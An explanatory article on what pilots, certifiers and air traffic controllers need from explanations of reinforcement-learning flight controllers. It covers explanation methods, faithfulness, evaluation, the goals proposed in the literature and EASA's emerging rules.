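# What end users need from explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

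## What is a reinforcement-learning agent, and what is there to explain?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Researchers have trained agents to play Go and Atari games, grasp objects with robot arms, run traffic lights and fly simulated aircraft. Many recent agents store what they have learned in a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how an agent will behave. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on making agents' behaviour understandable to people.

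In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, a master's thesis on a simulated Cessna Citation jet, Lemos (2022) names pilots and certification organisations as the end users of a learned flight controller. An end user in this sense operates, supervises or approves the agent and knows the task, but need not know machine learning. Lemos argues that aviation requires these users to know how the automation reaches its decisions, and that learned controllers may never be used in real flight control systems if users cannot know this. The literature on explainable AI lists several goals for explanations to people who know the task and use the model: informativeness, trustworthiness, causality, transferability, confidence and interactivity. What each goal requires of an explanation depends on what an RL agent is and how it comes to act as it does.

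### States, actions and rewards

A pitch controller holds an aircraft's nose at a chosen pitch, the angle between the nose and the horizon. It does this by moving the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. According to Lemos, engineers design a conventional autopilot by working out the aircraft's dynamics at many operating points and storing suitable controller settings in look-up tables. An RL controller starts without these tables. It tries elevator movements, usually in a simulator, and gradually favours those that earned more reward.

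At each moment the agent observes a state, the set of measurements the designer has chosen to give it. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022), the state includes the gaps between actual and desired flight angles and the aircraft's rotation rates. A smaller state speeds up learning but gives the agent less information. The choice of state also limits what anyone can later explain. If the designer leaves out airspeed, "because we were slow" cannot be the agent's reason for any action, even if it sounds sensible to a pilot.

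The agent then picks an action. The pitch controller in *Attitude Control of Highly Maneuverable Aircraft Using an Improved Q-learning* (2022) chooses from 21 elevator deflections, from −0.25 to +0.25 radians in steps of 0.025. The aircraft responds and enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that rates the step. This controller's reward falls as the aircraft strays from the desired state, and an aggressive elevator movement incurs a 10,000-point penalty. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

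Rewards arrive step by step, but the agent's aim is their sum over the whole run, which RL researchers call the return. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, and the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

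Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. $\tau$ is one possible run of states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, since gusts vary from flight to flight. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, gives several reasons for discounting, including that distant rewards are less certain and that discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. The discounted sum cannot exceed the largest single reward divided by $1-\gamma$.

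The Q-value applies the same sum to a single choice. Written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, it is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the nose is four degrees too low and the reward at each step is simply minus the error in degrees. A gentle elevator command closes the gap slowly. A hard one closes it at once, but the nose then overshoots and swings back. With invented numbers, and no error after the fourth step, the two commands compare like this:

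| Command | Rewards over four steps | Q-value at γ = 0.9 | Q-value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | −4, −2, −1, 0 | −6.61 | −5.25 |
| Hard | −4, 0, −3, −3 | −8.62 | −5.13 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses the gentle command, and one with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses the hard command. The aircraft, state and reward are the same in both columns. A pilot who asks why the controller moved the elevator so sharply would get the true but unexpected answer that an engineer had set the discount factor low, so the later overshoot hardly counted.

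In practice the agent has to learn its Q-values. Q-learning, the method behind the controller with 21 deflections, starts from rough guesses and corrects them after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)$$

The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. For a small problem, the Q-values fit in a table that an engineer can inspect cell by cell. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the Q-values instead, which causes much of the opacity of modern agents.

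### Why a single classification is easier to explain

Much of the work on explaining neural networks developed around image classifiers, which take an image and return a label. In training, the correct label is available immediately, and one image has no influence on the next. Someone who asks why the network labeled an image "dog" can look for the reason in that image.

The pitch controller chooses commands partly for their later effects. As in the table above, an elevator command may earn its reward or penalty several steps later, after other commands have been given. A heat map of the inputs that mattered when the agent chose a command does not show the overshoot the agent was avoiding. Bekkemoen's main argument for methods specific to RL is that the agent must weigh short-term and long-term consequences together, which explanation methods from supervised learning (training on examples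 with known answers) do not account for.

The reward is another source of trouble, because a designer wrote it and the agent optimises it exactly as written. Flight-control papers show how many small judgements go into a reward. *Robust Auto-landing Control of an agile Regional Jet Using Fuzzy Q-learning* (2023) penalises any elevator change of more than 0.1 radians. The fault-tolerant controller mentioned earlier uses reward weights that its designers found by trial and error. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures heading by the aircraft's direction of travel. Measuring it by where the nose points would have penalised the agent for "crabbing", the sideways flight that a crosswind may require. The same reward includes a term for rotation rates to keep training stable. An explanation that cited this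 term would be accurate but would still puzzle a pilot, because stable training has nothing to do with flying the aircraft.

What a reward omits matters as much as what it includes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026) reports a controller that, after 6,000 training episodes, brought a tumbling simulated aircraft back under control. Its designers concluded that the control inputs would improve if the reward also accounted for how fast those inputs change, though this would make the reward more complicated. If an end user finds such a controller's movements abrupt, the agent may have learned its task well from a reward that did not include smoothness.

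In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations mainly because of this kind of gap, where the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, for instance because the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. They do not think every system needs explaining. They exempt aircraft collision avoidance, for example, because long study and validation can justify trust without an account of each decision. That is a fair challenge to anyone who wants explanations in the cockpit, but a newly learned controller lacks that record, and its reward is the kind of incomplete objective they describe.

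An agent's actions also determine which states it encounters and therefore what it learns about, whereas a classifier learns from a dataset that somebody else assembled. Once a pitch controller has become good at staying near the desired angle, it spends most of its training there, so its Q-values for a steep nose-up attitude at low speed may be based on a few early accidents. A Delft thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, describes the result for flight control, where it is difficult or even impossible to determine how such controllers fail and how they will react in untested situations.

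### One action, a sequence of events, or the whole policy

The question "Why did the agent do that?" can mean several things. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they try to explain and how. A paper may try to explain one action in one state, a particular sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment, or the whole policy.

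A pilot who sees the elevator move unexpectedly needs an explanation of one action. Methods for this either identify the features of the state that influenced the choice (the nose was already rising fast) or describe the expected outcome (a stronger command would have overshot). An investigator who wants to know how the aircraft went from level flight to a near-stall in twenty seconds needs an explanation of a sequence of steps. Some methods identify the steps that most affected the result, while others replay the episode with a different action at some point and compare what follows. A certification specialist who must decide whether the controller is acceptable throughout its permitted range of speeds and altitudes needs an explanation of the whole policy. For this, researchers offer readable rules, summaries of typical or critical behaviour, and visual tools.

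Researchers have studied these questions very unevenly. Saulières counts 176 works on the policy, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences. Saulières suspects that this imbalance comes from the habits of classifier research, since a classifier has single decisions and an overall model but no history. The gap matters in aviation because an incident unfolds over time and can develop without any single elevator command looking wrong.

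XRL took the distinction between local and global explanations from classifier research. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global one covers the whole policy. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people need local explanations to justify a specific decision, and global ones for scientific understanding or to find systematic bias. Explanations of sequences fit neither label well, so Saulières's three targets are also useful.

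### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

An engineer can also design a policy to be readable from the start. Researchers call such policies intrinsically interpretable. For example, a decision tree for the pitch controller might test whether the nose is more than two degrees low, then whether it is already rising, and end in an elevator setting. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path taken for a single decision is a local one.

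Making an agent readable has drawbacks. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary trees divide up the states along one measurement at a time. A sensible pitch rule often depends on a combination of measurements, such as the error plus some multiple of the rate of rotation. A tree can only approximate that combination with many small splits, which make it harder to read. It is less clear how much performance a designer gives up for readability. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that transparent RL algorithms can match the best results on particular tasks, but that researchers had built most of them for only one task.

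The alternative is to train an opaque policy and explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. The Delft thesis on untested situations does this with SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Another approach trains a readable surrogate to imitate the opaque policy. VIPER, for example, fits decision trees to the original agent's choices and concentrates on critical states, where the worst available action would lead to a far worse result than following the policy. For the pitch controller, that means more attention to the approach to a stall than to level cruise. But the original policy still flies the aircraft, and Milani and colleagues note that the user sees an approximation of it. They add that the surrogate learns only from states the original agent visited, so it may go wrong in new ones.

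### Mental models and faithfulness

An explanation has to change the user's mental model, which is the user's own picture of how the agent works and the basis for predicting what it will do. Pilots form a mental model of any automation they fly with, whether or not it is explained to them. Heuillet and colleagues describe two ways to examine a mental model, both taken from earlier work on explainable AI. Researchers can ask users afterwards how the agent works and what it achieves, or have them predict its next action. The prediction test is harder to pass by accident, because users can give a fluent account of a controller and still be wrong about what it will do in the next gust.

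The right explanation also depends on who is asking and how much time they have. Bekkemoen notes that an explanation that helps AI researchers may be useless to end users, who have different goals and expertise. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that a person operating a plant must understand an explanation quickly, while someone checking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. Pilots and certification staff differ in a similar way.

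An explanation can improve a user's mental model only if it is true of the agent. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the agent's behaviour. Bekkemoen finds that the literature does not clearly distinguish faithfulness from "fidelity", and that researchers often measure the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the original.

That figure can be misleading. Suppose a tree picks the same elevator setting as the neural network in 98 of 100 sampled states. If the samples come from ordinary flight, the two disagreements may both lie near the stall, where the user most needs the tree to be right. Even perfect agreement in the samples would not show that the network and the tree use the same measurements. If two measurements rise and fall together in the samples, the tree may use one and the network the other, and their outputs may then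 differ in states where the two measurements no longer move together.

Unfaithful explanations can also be persuasive. Some researchers have collected explanations that people gave for an agent's actions and trained a second model to produce similar ones. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalisations may be plausible without being valid, and may raise users' trust even though they aren't based on how the agent decides. For a pilot, this could be worse than having no explanation, because a pilot without one at least knows that information is missing.

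### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of testing whether an explanation works. The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which domain experts do the real task or part of it. For the pitch controller, pilots might fly in a simulator with and without the explanation while researchers record how often the pilots catch the controller's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a human baseline, which measures how much an explanation from another person would have helped.

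Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change to produce a different output. Such studies are cheaper and can include many more people. In XRL, they often involve games and online volunteers or paid workers. They cannot show on their own whether the results carry over to a cockpit.

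Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or a surrogate's agreement with the original policy. A shallow tree is a good sign only if studies have shown that people understand shallow trees better. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model, but they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

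Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that fall directly within XRL, only 55 tested their method in a user study. A study with laypeople playing a game counts the same as one with pilots.

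## Where do the five goals come from?

Lemos sets five goals for explanations given to the end users of a flight controller: trustworthiness, causality, transferability, confidence and interactivity. He took them from the literature on explainable AI, not from interviews with pilots or certifiers. Most of that literature concerned models that classify or predict, and some of the goals are awkward to apply to an agent that flies an aircraft.

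### From five aims to nine

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked why people want interpretable models. Many researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and their reasons for wanting interpretability varied. He sorted these reasons into five: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. He argued that all five arise because developers score a model on its predictions, while the people who deploy it also care about things the score doesn't measure, such as whether a hiring model's decisions are legal.

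Lipton had already included three of Lemos's five goals, all but confidence and interactivity. He also included informativeness, which Lemos later left out. Lipton mainly considered supervised learning and deliberately left RL outside his main analysis, although a few of his examples of explanation methods involve RL agents. In discussing future work, he noted that RL agents can learn what their own actions cause in the world, whereas supervised models learn associations that may not be causal. But an RL agent still needs a precise numerical objective, so RL is little help where people struggle to put what they want into numbers.

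His discussion of trust is more careful than the short definitions that came later. He argued that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, then an accurate enough model is trustworthy and an explanation adds nothing. Trust might instead mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand control to it. For handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose two pitch controllers each fail once in a thousand flights, the first in violent gusts that most pilots couldn't handle and the second on calm approaches that any pilot could fly. Handing control to the first adds little risk, but the second still needs a pilot's supervision.

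In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) extended the list to nine. They reviewed about 400 works and found little agreement on what an explainable model should achieve. To classify the works, they defined trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, fairness, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness, and listed the publications that pursue each. They listed more than 100 publications for informativeness and 50 for transferability, but far fewer for the other goals that Lemos adopted: 15 for confidence, nine for trustworthiness, eight for interactivity and seven for causality. These attributions are rough, since the review cites Lipton for confidence, which is not one of his five aims, and doesn't cite him for causality, even though it is one of them.

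The nine goals therefore come from the reasons that researchers gave for their work, and few of those researchers were users. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) divides stakeholders into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and notes that users generally do not contribute to the literature. A researcher may well guess correctly what a pilot needs, but the number of papers containing the same guess is not evidence that it is correct.

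### What the definitions leave open

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended when facing a given problem. They don't specify where the confidence should come from. A pilot could gain it from a thousand hours of good performance, or from a fluent explanation of a bad controller. They do warn that a model isn't explainable just because it inspires trust, and they concede that trustworthiness is hard to measure. For a pilot, the goal is worth having only if the confidence is well founded and applies to the task at hand, since good behaviour in cruise is little evidence of how a controller will handle an approach in a crosswind.

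Causality fits RL worst of the five goals. In the review, causality means finding causal relations among the variables in a dataset. A model learns only correlations, but someone who can interpret the model may spot a relation worth testing by experiment. This is useful to a medical researcher who hopes to learn about a disease from a diagnostic model, but a pilot rarely wants to learn aerodynamics from a pitch controller. When the elevator moves sharply, the pilot wants to know what caused the movement or what it will lead to.

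Other works define causality differently. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), it means that controlled changes to the input affect the model's behaviour. The pitch controller would meet this standard if altering the measured rotation rate altered the elevator command. Doshi-Velez and Kim require that a predicted change also occur in the real system. If a simulator predicts that extra elevator will raise the nose by two degrees, the real nose must rise by two degrees. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) applies the idea to explanations, which should preferably be causal so that they give the true reasons for a prediction. A controller can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it might respond consistently to changes in its airspeed reading even though it was trained in a simulator that misrepresents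 how airspeed affects the real aircraft.

The definition of transferability combines two aims: showing the boundaries within which a model works, and helping someone reuse what the model has learned on another problem. Lipton illustrates why boundaries matter with an example from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. These patients did die less often in the hospital's data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would lose that extra care and the predictions would no longer hold. A pitch controller could acquire a similar fault if every steep climb in its training took place at full thrust. Its pilot needs to know about that limit, but has little use for moving the controller to another aircraft. *Interpretable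 Deep Learning* (2021) classes transferability, like fairness and privacy, as a standard for models rather than a quality of explanations.

According to the review, confidence generalises robustness and stability, and an explainable model should contain "information about the confidence of its working regime". This could mean an engineer's measurements of how steady the controller is in given conditions, or the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The review also uses "confidence" to define trustworthiness, which makes the term less clear. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) gives it another meaning, making people confident when they use a system, and cites the review among its sources for this. These meanings can conflict. A warning that the controller is unstable in the present gusts gives information about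 its working regime but should make the pilot less confident.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interactivity as a model's ability to be interactive with its user, and add that users' ability to "tweak" models ensures success where end users matter. This is a property of the model, so even a system that explains nothing, such as a thermostat, can have it. The definition also does not distinguish between questioning a system and changing it. A certifier might welcome a controller that answers pilots' questions but object strongly to one that pilots can retune in flight. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) instead treat interactivity as a property of the explanation. The system gives a short answer, and the user asks for more detail where needed.

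Most of these definitions describe a good model, which may not explain anything. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that interpretability can help people judge whether a system has other desirable properties, such as reliability, robustness and causality. On this reading, an explanation serves transferability if it lets the pilot find out where the controller stops behaving as expected, and confidence if it shows how stable the controller is now. Interactivity fits less well, because questioning an agent is a way to get explanations rather than a property they help to check.

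### How experts became end users

Heuillet and colleagues arranged the nine goals by audience in a table inspired by a diagram in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' review. Lemos credits his own table to the review, but its wording is almost identical to theirs. Both tables have five audiences, including developers and executives. Only the row for experts lists different goals in the two:

| Audience | Who they are | Why they want explanations | Goals |
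|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Domain experts and users of the model, such as doctors and insurance agents | To trust the model and gain scientific knowledge | Trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, interactivity |
| Experts, renamed "end-users" | As above | As above | Trustworthiness, causality, transferability, confidence, interactivity |
| Users | People affected by the model's decisions | To understand their situation and check that decisions are fair | Trustworthiness, informativeness, fairness, accessibility, interactivity, privacy awareness |
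| Regulation | Regulatory bodies and agencies | To certify that the model complies with legislation, and for audits | Causality, informativeness, confidence, fairness, privacy awareness |

Lemos renamed the experts because aviation experts, such as pilots, may know nothing about AI. That is reasonable, but the table already has a row for users, who here would be the passengers. The experts' purposes also include gaining scientific knowledge, which fits causality as a relation among data but has little to do with flying an aircraft.

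The renamed row omits informativeness, and Lemos gives no reason. He may have picked out only the goals marked for domain experts in the table by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. They list domain experts as an audience for exactly the five goals that Lemos kept, and give the audience for informativeness as "All". The omission could also be a slip, since Lemos's own table keeps informativeness for the other four audiences. In the article that forms part of his thesis, Lemos cites their review as the source of the five main goals for end users, although the review lists informativeness as a goal for everyone.

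Informativeness, as the review defines it, is especially relevant to RL, although there is a case for leaving it out because a goal that every audience shares doesn't help anyone choose between explanation methods for pilots. The review uses the term for the information a user needs to connect the problem a model solves with the different problem the user faces. For example, a pitch controller may earn its reward for small errors and gentle commands, while the pilot is trying to land the aircraft safely. If the controller holds the nose steady as the aircraft sinks below its approach path, the pilot needs to know that the designers never put the path into the reward. None of the remaining five goals clearly requires an explanation to include this information.

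Lemos counts certification organisations among his end users, but their work matches the table's row for regulation, which shares only causality and confidence with his five goals. The row also includes informativeness, which Lemos omits, so certifiers lose something by that omission too. The row is a doubtful guide to aviation, however, since fairness and privacy matter little for a pitch controller. Lemos was probably right to want transferability for certifiers, because a specialist who ignored where the controller's behaviour stops holding would miss one of the main dangers, but the table does not support including it.

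Heuillet and colleagues also remark that transferability may not affect a user who is unaware of it. They have in mind a developer who saves time by training one model for several tasks. The remark fits their table, where the "users" are people affected by decisions and the row for them omits transferability. But when the experts are relabelled "end-users", the remark seems to contradict the experts' row. The conflict disappears if transferability means the limits of the agent's behaviour, because a pilot who doesn't know about those limits is in more danger from them.

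People can also belong in more than one row of a table of audiences. Winikoff and colleagues report interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that the literature often treats correcting a system's mistakes as a developer's need, although people who work where the system is used may be better placed to notice errors. A test pilot, for example, flies the aircraft, supplies evidence for its approval and reports faults to the engineers, and so would fit several rows.

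### What other lists include

Another review, by Langer and colleagues, produced a very different list. It drew 29 "desiderata" (interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands) from more than 100 publications and assigned them to users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Causality, informativeness and interactivity are not on the list. The review assigns trustworthiness to regulators and transferability to developers. Confidence is the only one of Lemos's five goals that it assigns to users, and it defines this as users feeling confident. Users also want, among other things, a usable and safe system, control over it, and to learn its peculiarities.

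These assignments are also weak evidence, because Langer and colleagues relied mostly on common sense when a publication named no stakeholder, and most of the publications only claimed that explanations would help. Still, when two reviews of the same field disagree this much, the choice of goals probably depends a good deal on the reviewers.

Langer and colleagues also give understanding a special place in their model. An explanation method provides information that helps a person understand the system, and that understanding affects how far the person's desiderata are satisfied. Separating these steps helps to locate failures. For example, a pilot may misread a chart of the controller's reasons, or may read it correctly and find that it doesn't help them decide whether to take over. The five goals describe benefits at the end of this chain and leave out the understanding they depend on.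 *Beyond Expertise and Roles* treats understanding and trust as the two long-term goals, with shorter-term objectives and tasks beneath them.

None of the five goals explicitly requires an explanation to be true. The scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues, a checklist for specifying or assessing explanations, has a separate section on faithfulness, which they call veracity. This section covers how reliable the explanations are and what the developers did to make them reliable. For example, a system can build explanations from a log of what it did and which factors it considered. If a separate model produces the explanations, developers can vary the stated reasons in test scenarios and check whether the system's behaviour changes.

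The scoresheet also covers interactivity, confidence and "scope of generalisation", which overlaps with transferability, but it applies all three to individual explanations. In its loan-decision example, salary was the key factor only while certain other factors stayed within a given range. An equivalent for the pitch controller might be that the rate of rotation determined the elevator command only above a certain airspeed. A pilot could use that more easily than a general statement about where the controller works.

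How an explanation is presented also matters. A thick technical report could serve trustworthiness, causality, transferability and confidence and still be useless to a pilot with ten seconds to decide. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) takes three areas of human explanation from Miller's 2019 work on how people explain. Contrastive explanation answers questions such as why the controller raised the nose rather than holding it level. Explanation selection means choosing a few of the many contributing causes. By that standard, a complete list of the measurements behind an elevator command would be a poor explanation, even if every item were correct. Attribution theory concerns how people assign causes to behaviour, often by appealing to someone's intentions, goals or motives.

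Lemos partly addresses this by adding the condition that explanations should require no previous knowledge of RL. This condition resembles accessibility, one of the nine goals he did not adopt, which includes easing the burden on non-expert users.

Dazeley and colleagues adapt a psychological model of how laypeople explain behaviour into a framework for RL with seven parts: perception, expectation, disposition, goal, event, action and outcome. Suppose an aircraft loses 200 feet (the outcome). The agent may have lowered the nose (an action), or a downdraught may have pushed the aircraft down (an event). If the agent lowered the nose, it may have been trying to regain speed (a goal) because a drop below the safety threshold had changed its priorities (a disposition). A faulty airspeed reading (a perception) could have started all this. Expectation covers the cultural conditions that people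 place on the agent's behaviour. A pilot deciding whether to intervene needs to know whether the cause was a downdraught, a deliberate descent or a sensor fault, and finding causal relations in the training data would not reveal this.

According to Dazeley and colleagues, most XRL research covers only perception, action and outcome. They argue that an agent with a single preset goal needs no explanation of that goal, because users often know it already or can work it out by watching. Flight controllers often have more complicated goals. The reward in Lemos's controller, for example, covers pitch tracking, passenger comfort and an altitude limit. Someone who sees the nose rise cannot tell which of these prompted the command.

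The five goals also leave out much of what people need after something has gone wrong. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, includes debugging and accountability among the reasons for explaining, along with appropriate reliance and decision support. Lipton discusses explanations that people can contest, which would rest on claims that someone could show to be false and would offer a way to change the decision if someone did.

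IEEE P7001, a transparency standard that Winikoff and colleagues build on, distinguishes end users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. An end user might want answers to "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if...?", while a certifier needs to know what steps the developers took to verify and validate the system. An explanation of an elevator command cannot give the certifier that information, even if it serves the five goals well.

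## What do pilots, air traffic controllers and certification staff ask for?

Lemos writes that pilots and certifiers must always know how automation reaches its decisions, citing a 2019 document by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. EASA has since written much more about systems that learn, and now asks for something less absolute. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should suit the situation. A pilot can have this information without being able to trace an elevator command through a neural network.

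This only partly matches the five goals. Transferability covers a system's limitations, and an account of its outputs may serve causality, but its intended function is closer to informativeness, which Lemos left out. Lemos also treats "trustworthiness" as something an explanation should provide, whereas EASA uses the term more broadly, for the aim of a framework that includes engineering evidence, human oversight and ethics as well as explanations. Under that framework, good explanations could not make up for poor test results.

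### During the flight and afterwards

EASA's main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, and Issue 02 (2024) divides explainability into two kinds. It puts "operational" explainability under human factors, alongside error management and interface design. It puts "development and post-ops" explainability under AI assurance, the evidence that engineers built and tested the system properly. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the next issue of the paper, describes operational explainability as giving users the right information at the right moment and level of detail. Development explainability is the deeper technical view that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need.

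Suppose the pitch controller raises the nose sharply during an approach. To decide whether to take over, the pilot might need only a short message that the aircraft is too fast, with a warning that the gusts are stronger than any the engineers tested. An engineer would want to see the Q-values of the other elevator settings and how often the agent met similar states in training. A certifier would ask whether the controller does this elsewhere in its permitted range of speeds and altitudes.

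An accident investigator has to reconstruct the event from recordings. Ordinary flight data may not be enough, because the agent may have received a faulty airspeed reading while another instrument recorded the correct one. A useful recording would therefore include the agent's inputs and commands, the version of the policy on board and any explanation the pilot saw. The version matters because engineers who later apply an explanation method to an updated policy will be explaining a different controller from the one on the aircraft.

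In its conference paper, EASA suggests questions that authorities can put to applicants, few of which concern single decisions. It suggests asking what the system is for, what nobody should use it for, whether the test evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the applicant will detect worsening performance once the system is in service. It also suggests asking whether the role expected of the human is realistic when something goes wrong, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, although none of the five goals covers responsibility.

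EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people need training, alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover afterwards. For example, if the controller has been holding the nose up to compensate for a fault, the nose may drop when the pilot switches the controller off. The pilot needs to know how much the controller is compensating before taking over, and an explanation of why it chose its last command might not include that.

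### Whether the rules cover reinforcement learning

As of September 2026, EASA's draft guidance covers RL, but its proposed rules do not.

| EASA document | Date | Status | Does it cover RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published guidance, not binding | No |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed rules | No, planned for later |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance, comments due by 12 August 2026 | Yes |

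EASA sets out new rules for comment in a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA). It describes NPA 2025-07 as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without known answers), and EASA will extend it to RL later. EASA (2026) named RL among the techniques added in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper.

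EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, a system assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. A pitch controller that moves the elevator while a pilot supervises would fit Level 2. NPA 2025-07 covers that level of authority, but it does not cover the way such a controller learned.

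*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport* concludes that existing rules offer no adequate "acceptable means of compliance" for RL, meaning a recognised way to show that a design meets a rule. Aviation safety rules still apply to RL controllers, so manufacturers have to meet them without an agreed way to show that they have. The paper proposes its own certification requirements.

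Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period for NPA 2025-07 closed in March and that a second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation, is still to come. In its terms of reference for the work, EASA lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, air traffic management and aerodromes.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, affects aircraft mostly through these aviation rules. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One requirement is that the organisations using a system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. EASA's rulemaking dates therefore matter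 most to an aircraft manufacturer, and EASA has not yet adopted the rules.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from particular applications, whereas EASA is writing general guidance before it approves the first learned systems. In each project, the FAA works through the unusual questions with the applicant in documents called issue papers. Its 2024 roadmap on AI safety also distinguishes learned AI, which no longer changes once it is in service, from learning AI, which does. An RL controller could be either. A certifier can test exactly what will fly if engineers freeze the policy, but if it keeps adapting, both the test results and the explanations can go out of date.

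### What aviation professionals say they want

Regulatory documents show what regulators think pilots and controllers should have, but EASA has also surveyed aviation professionals about the ethics of AI. According to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026), they accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear responsibility and the ability for humans to intervene.

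The survey asked about AI in general, so it can't show whether a pilot would find a particular explanation of an RL controller useful. But the wish for clear responsibility does affect when explanations are needed. If pilots remain responsible for what the controller does, they need the relevant information while they can still act on it. An explanation that appears after the aircraft has left its approach path may help an investigator assign blame, but it comes too late to help the pilot prevent the deviation.

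Surveys also can't show whether people accept advice because its reasons are clear or because they would have done the same thing anyway. MAHALO, an EU-funded research project, set out to separate these two reasons by having air traffic controllers work on simulated conflict resolution, the task of keeping aircraft safely apart. It planned to vary the complexity of the traffic, the advice's "conformance" (how closely it matched each controller's own way of solving conflicts) and the system's "transparency" (how much of its reasoning the display showed). It also planned to measure controllers' understanding, trust, acceptance, workload and performance. The planned advisory system combined deep learning with RL.

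It is important to measure understanding separately from acceptance. Suppose a controller usually turns the faster of two converging aircraft, and the agent has learned to recommend the same. The controller will probably accept the advice with or without an explanation. If the agent has also learned the controller's habit of overlooking wind, the controller will readily accept advice that repeats this mistake. Unfamiliar advice is a better test of an explanation, because the controller then has to work out whether the agent has found a better solution or made an error.

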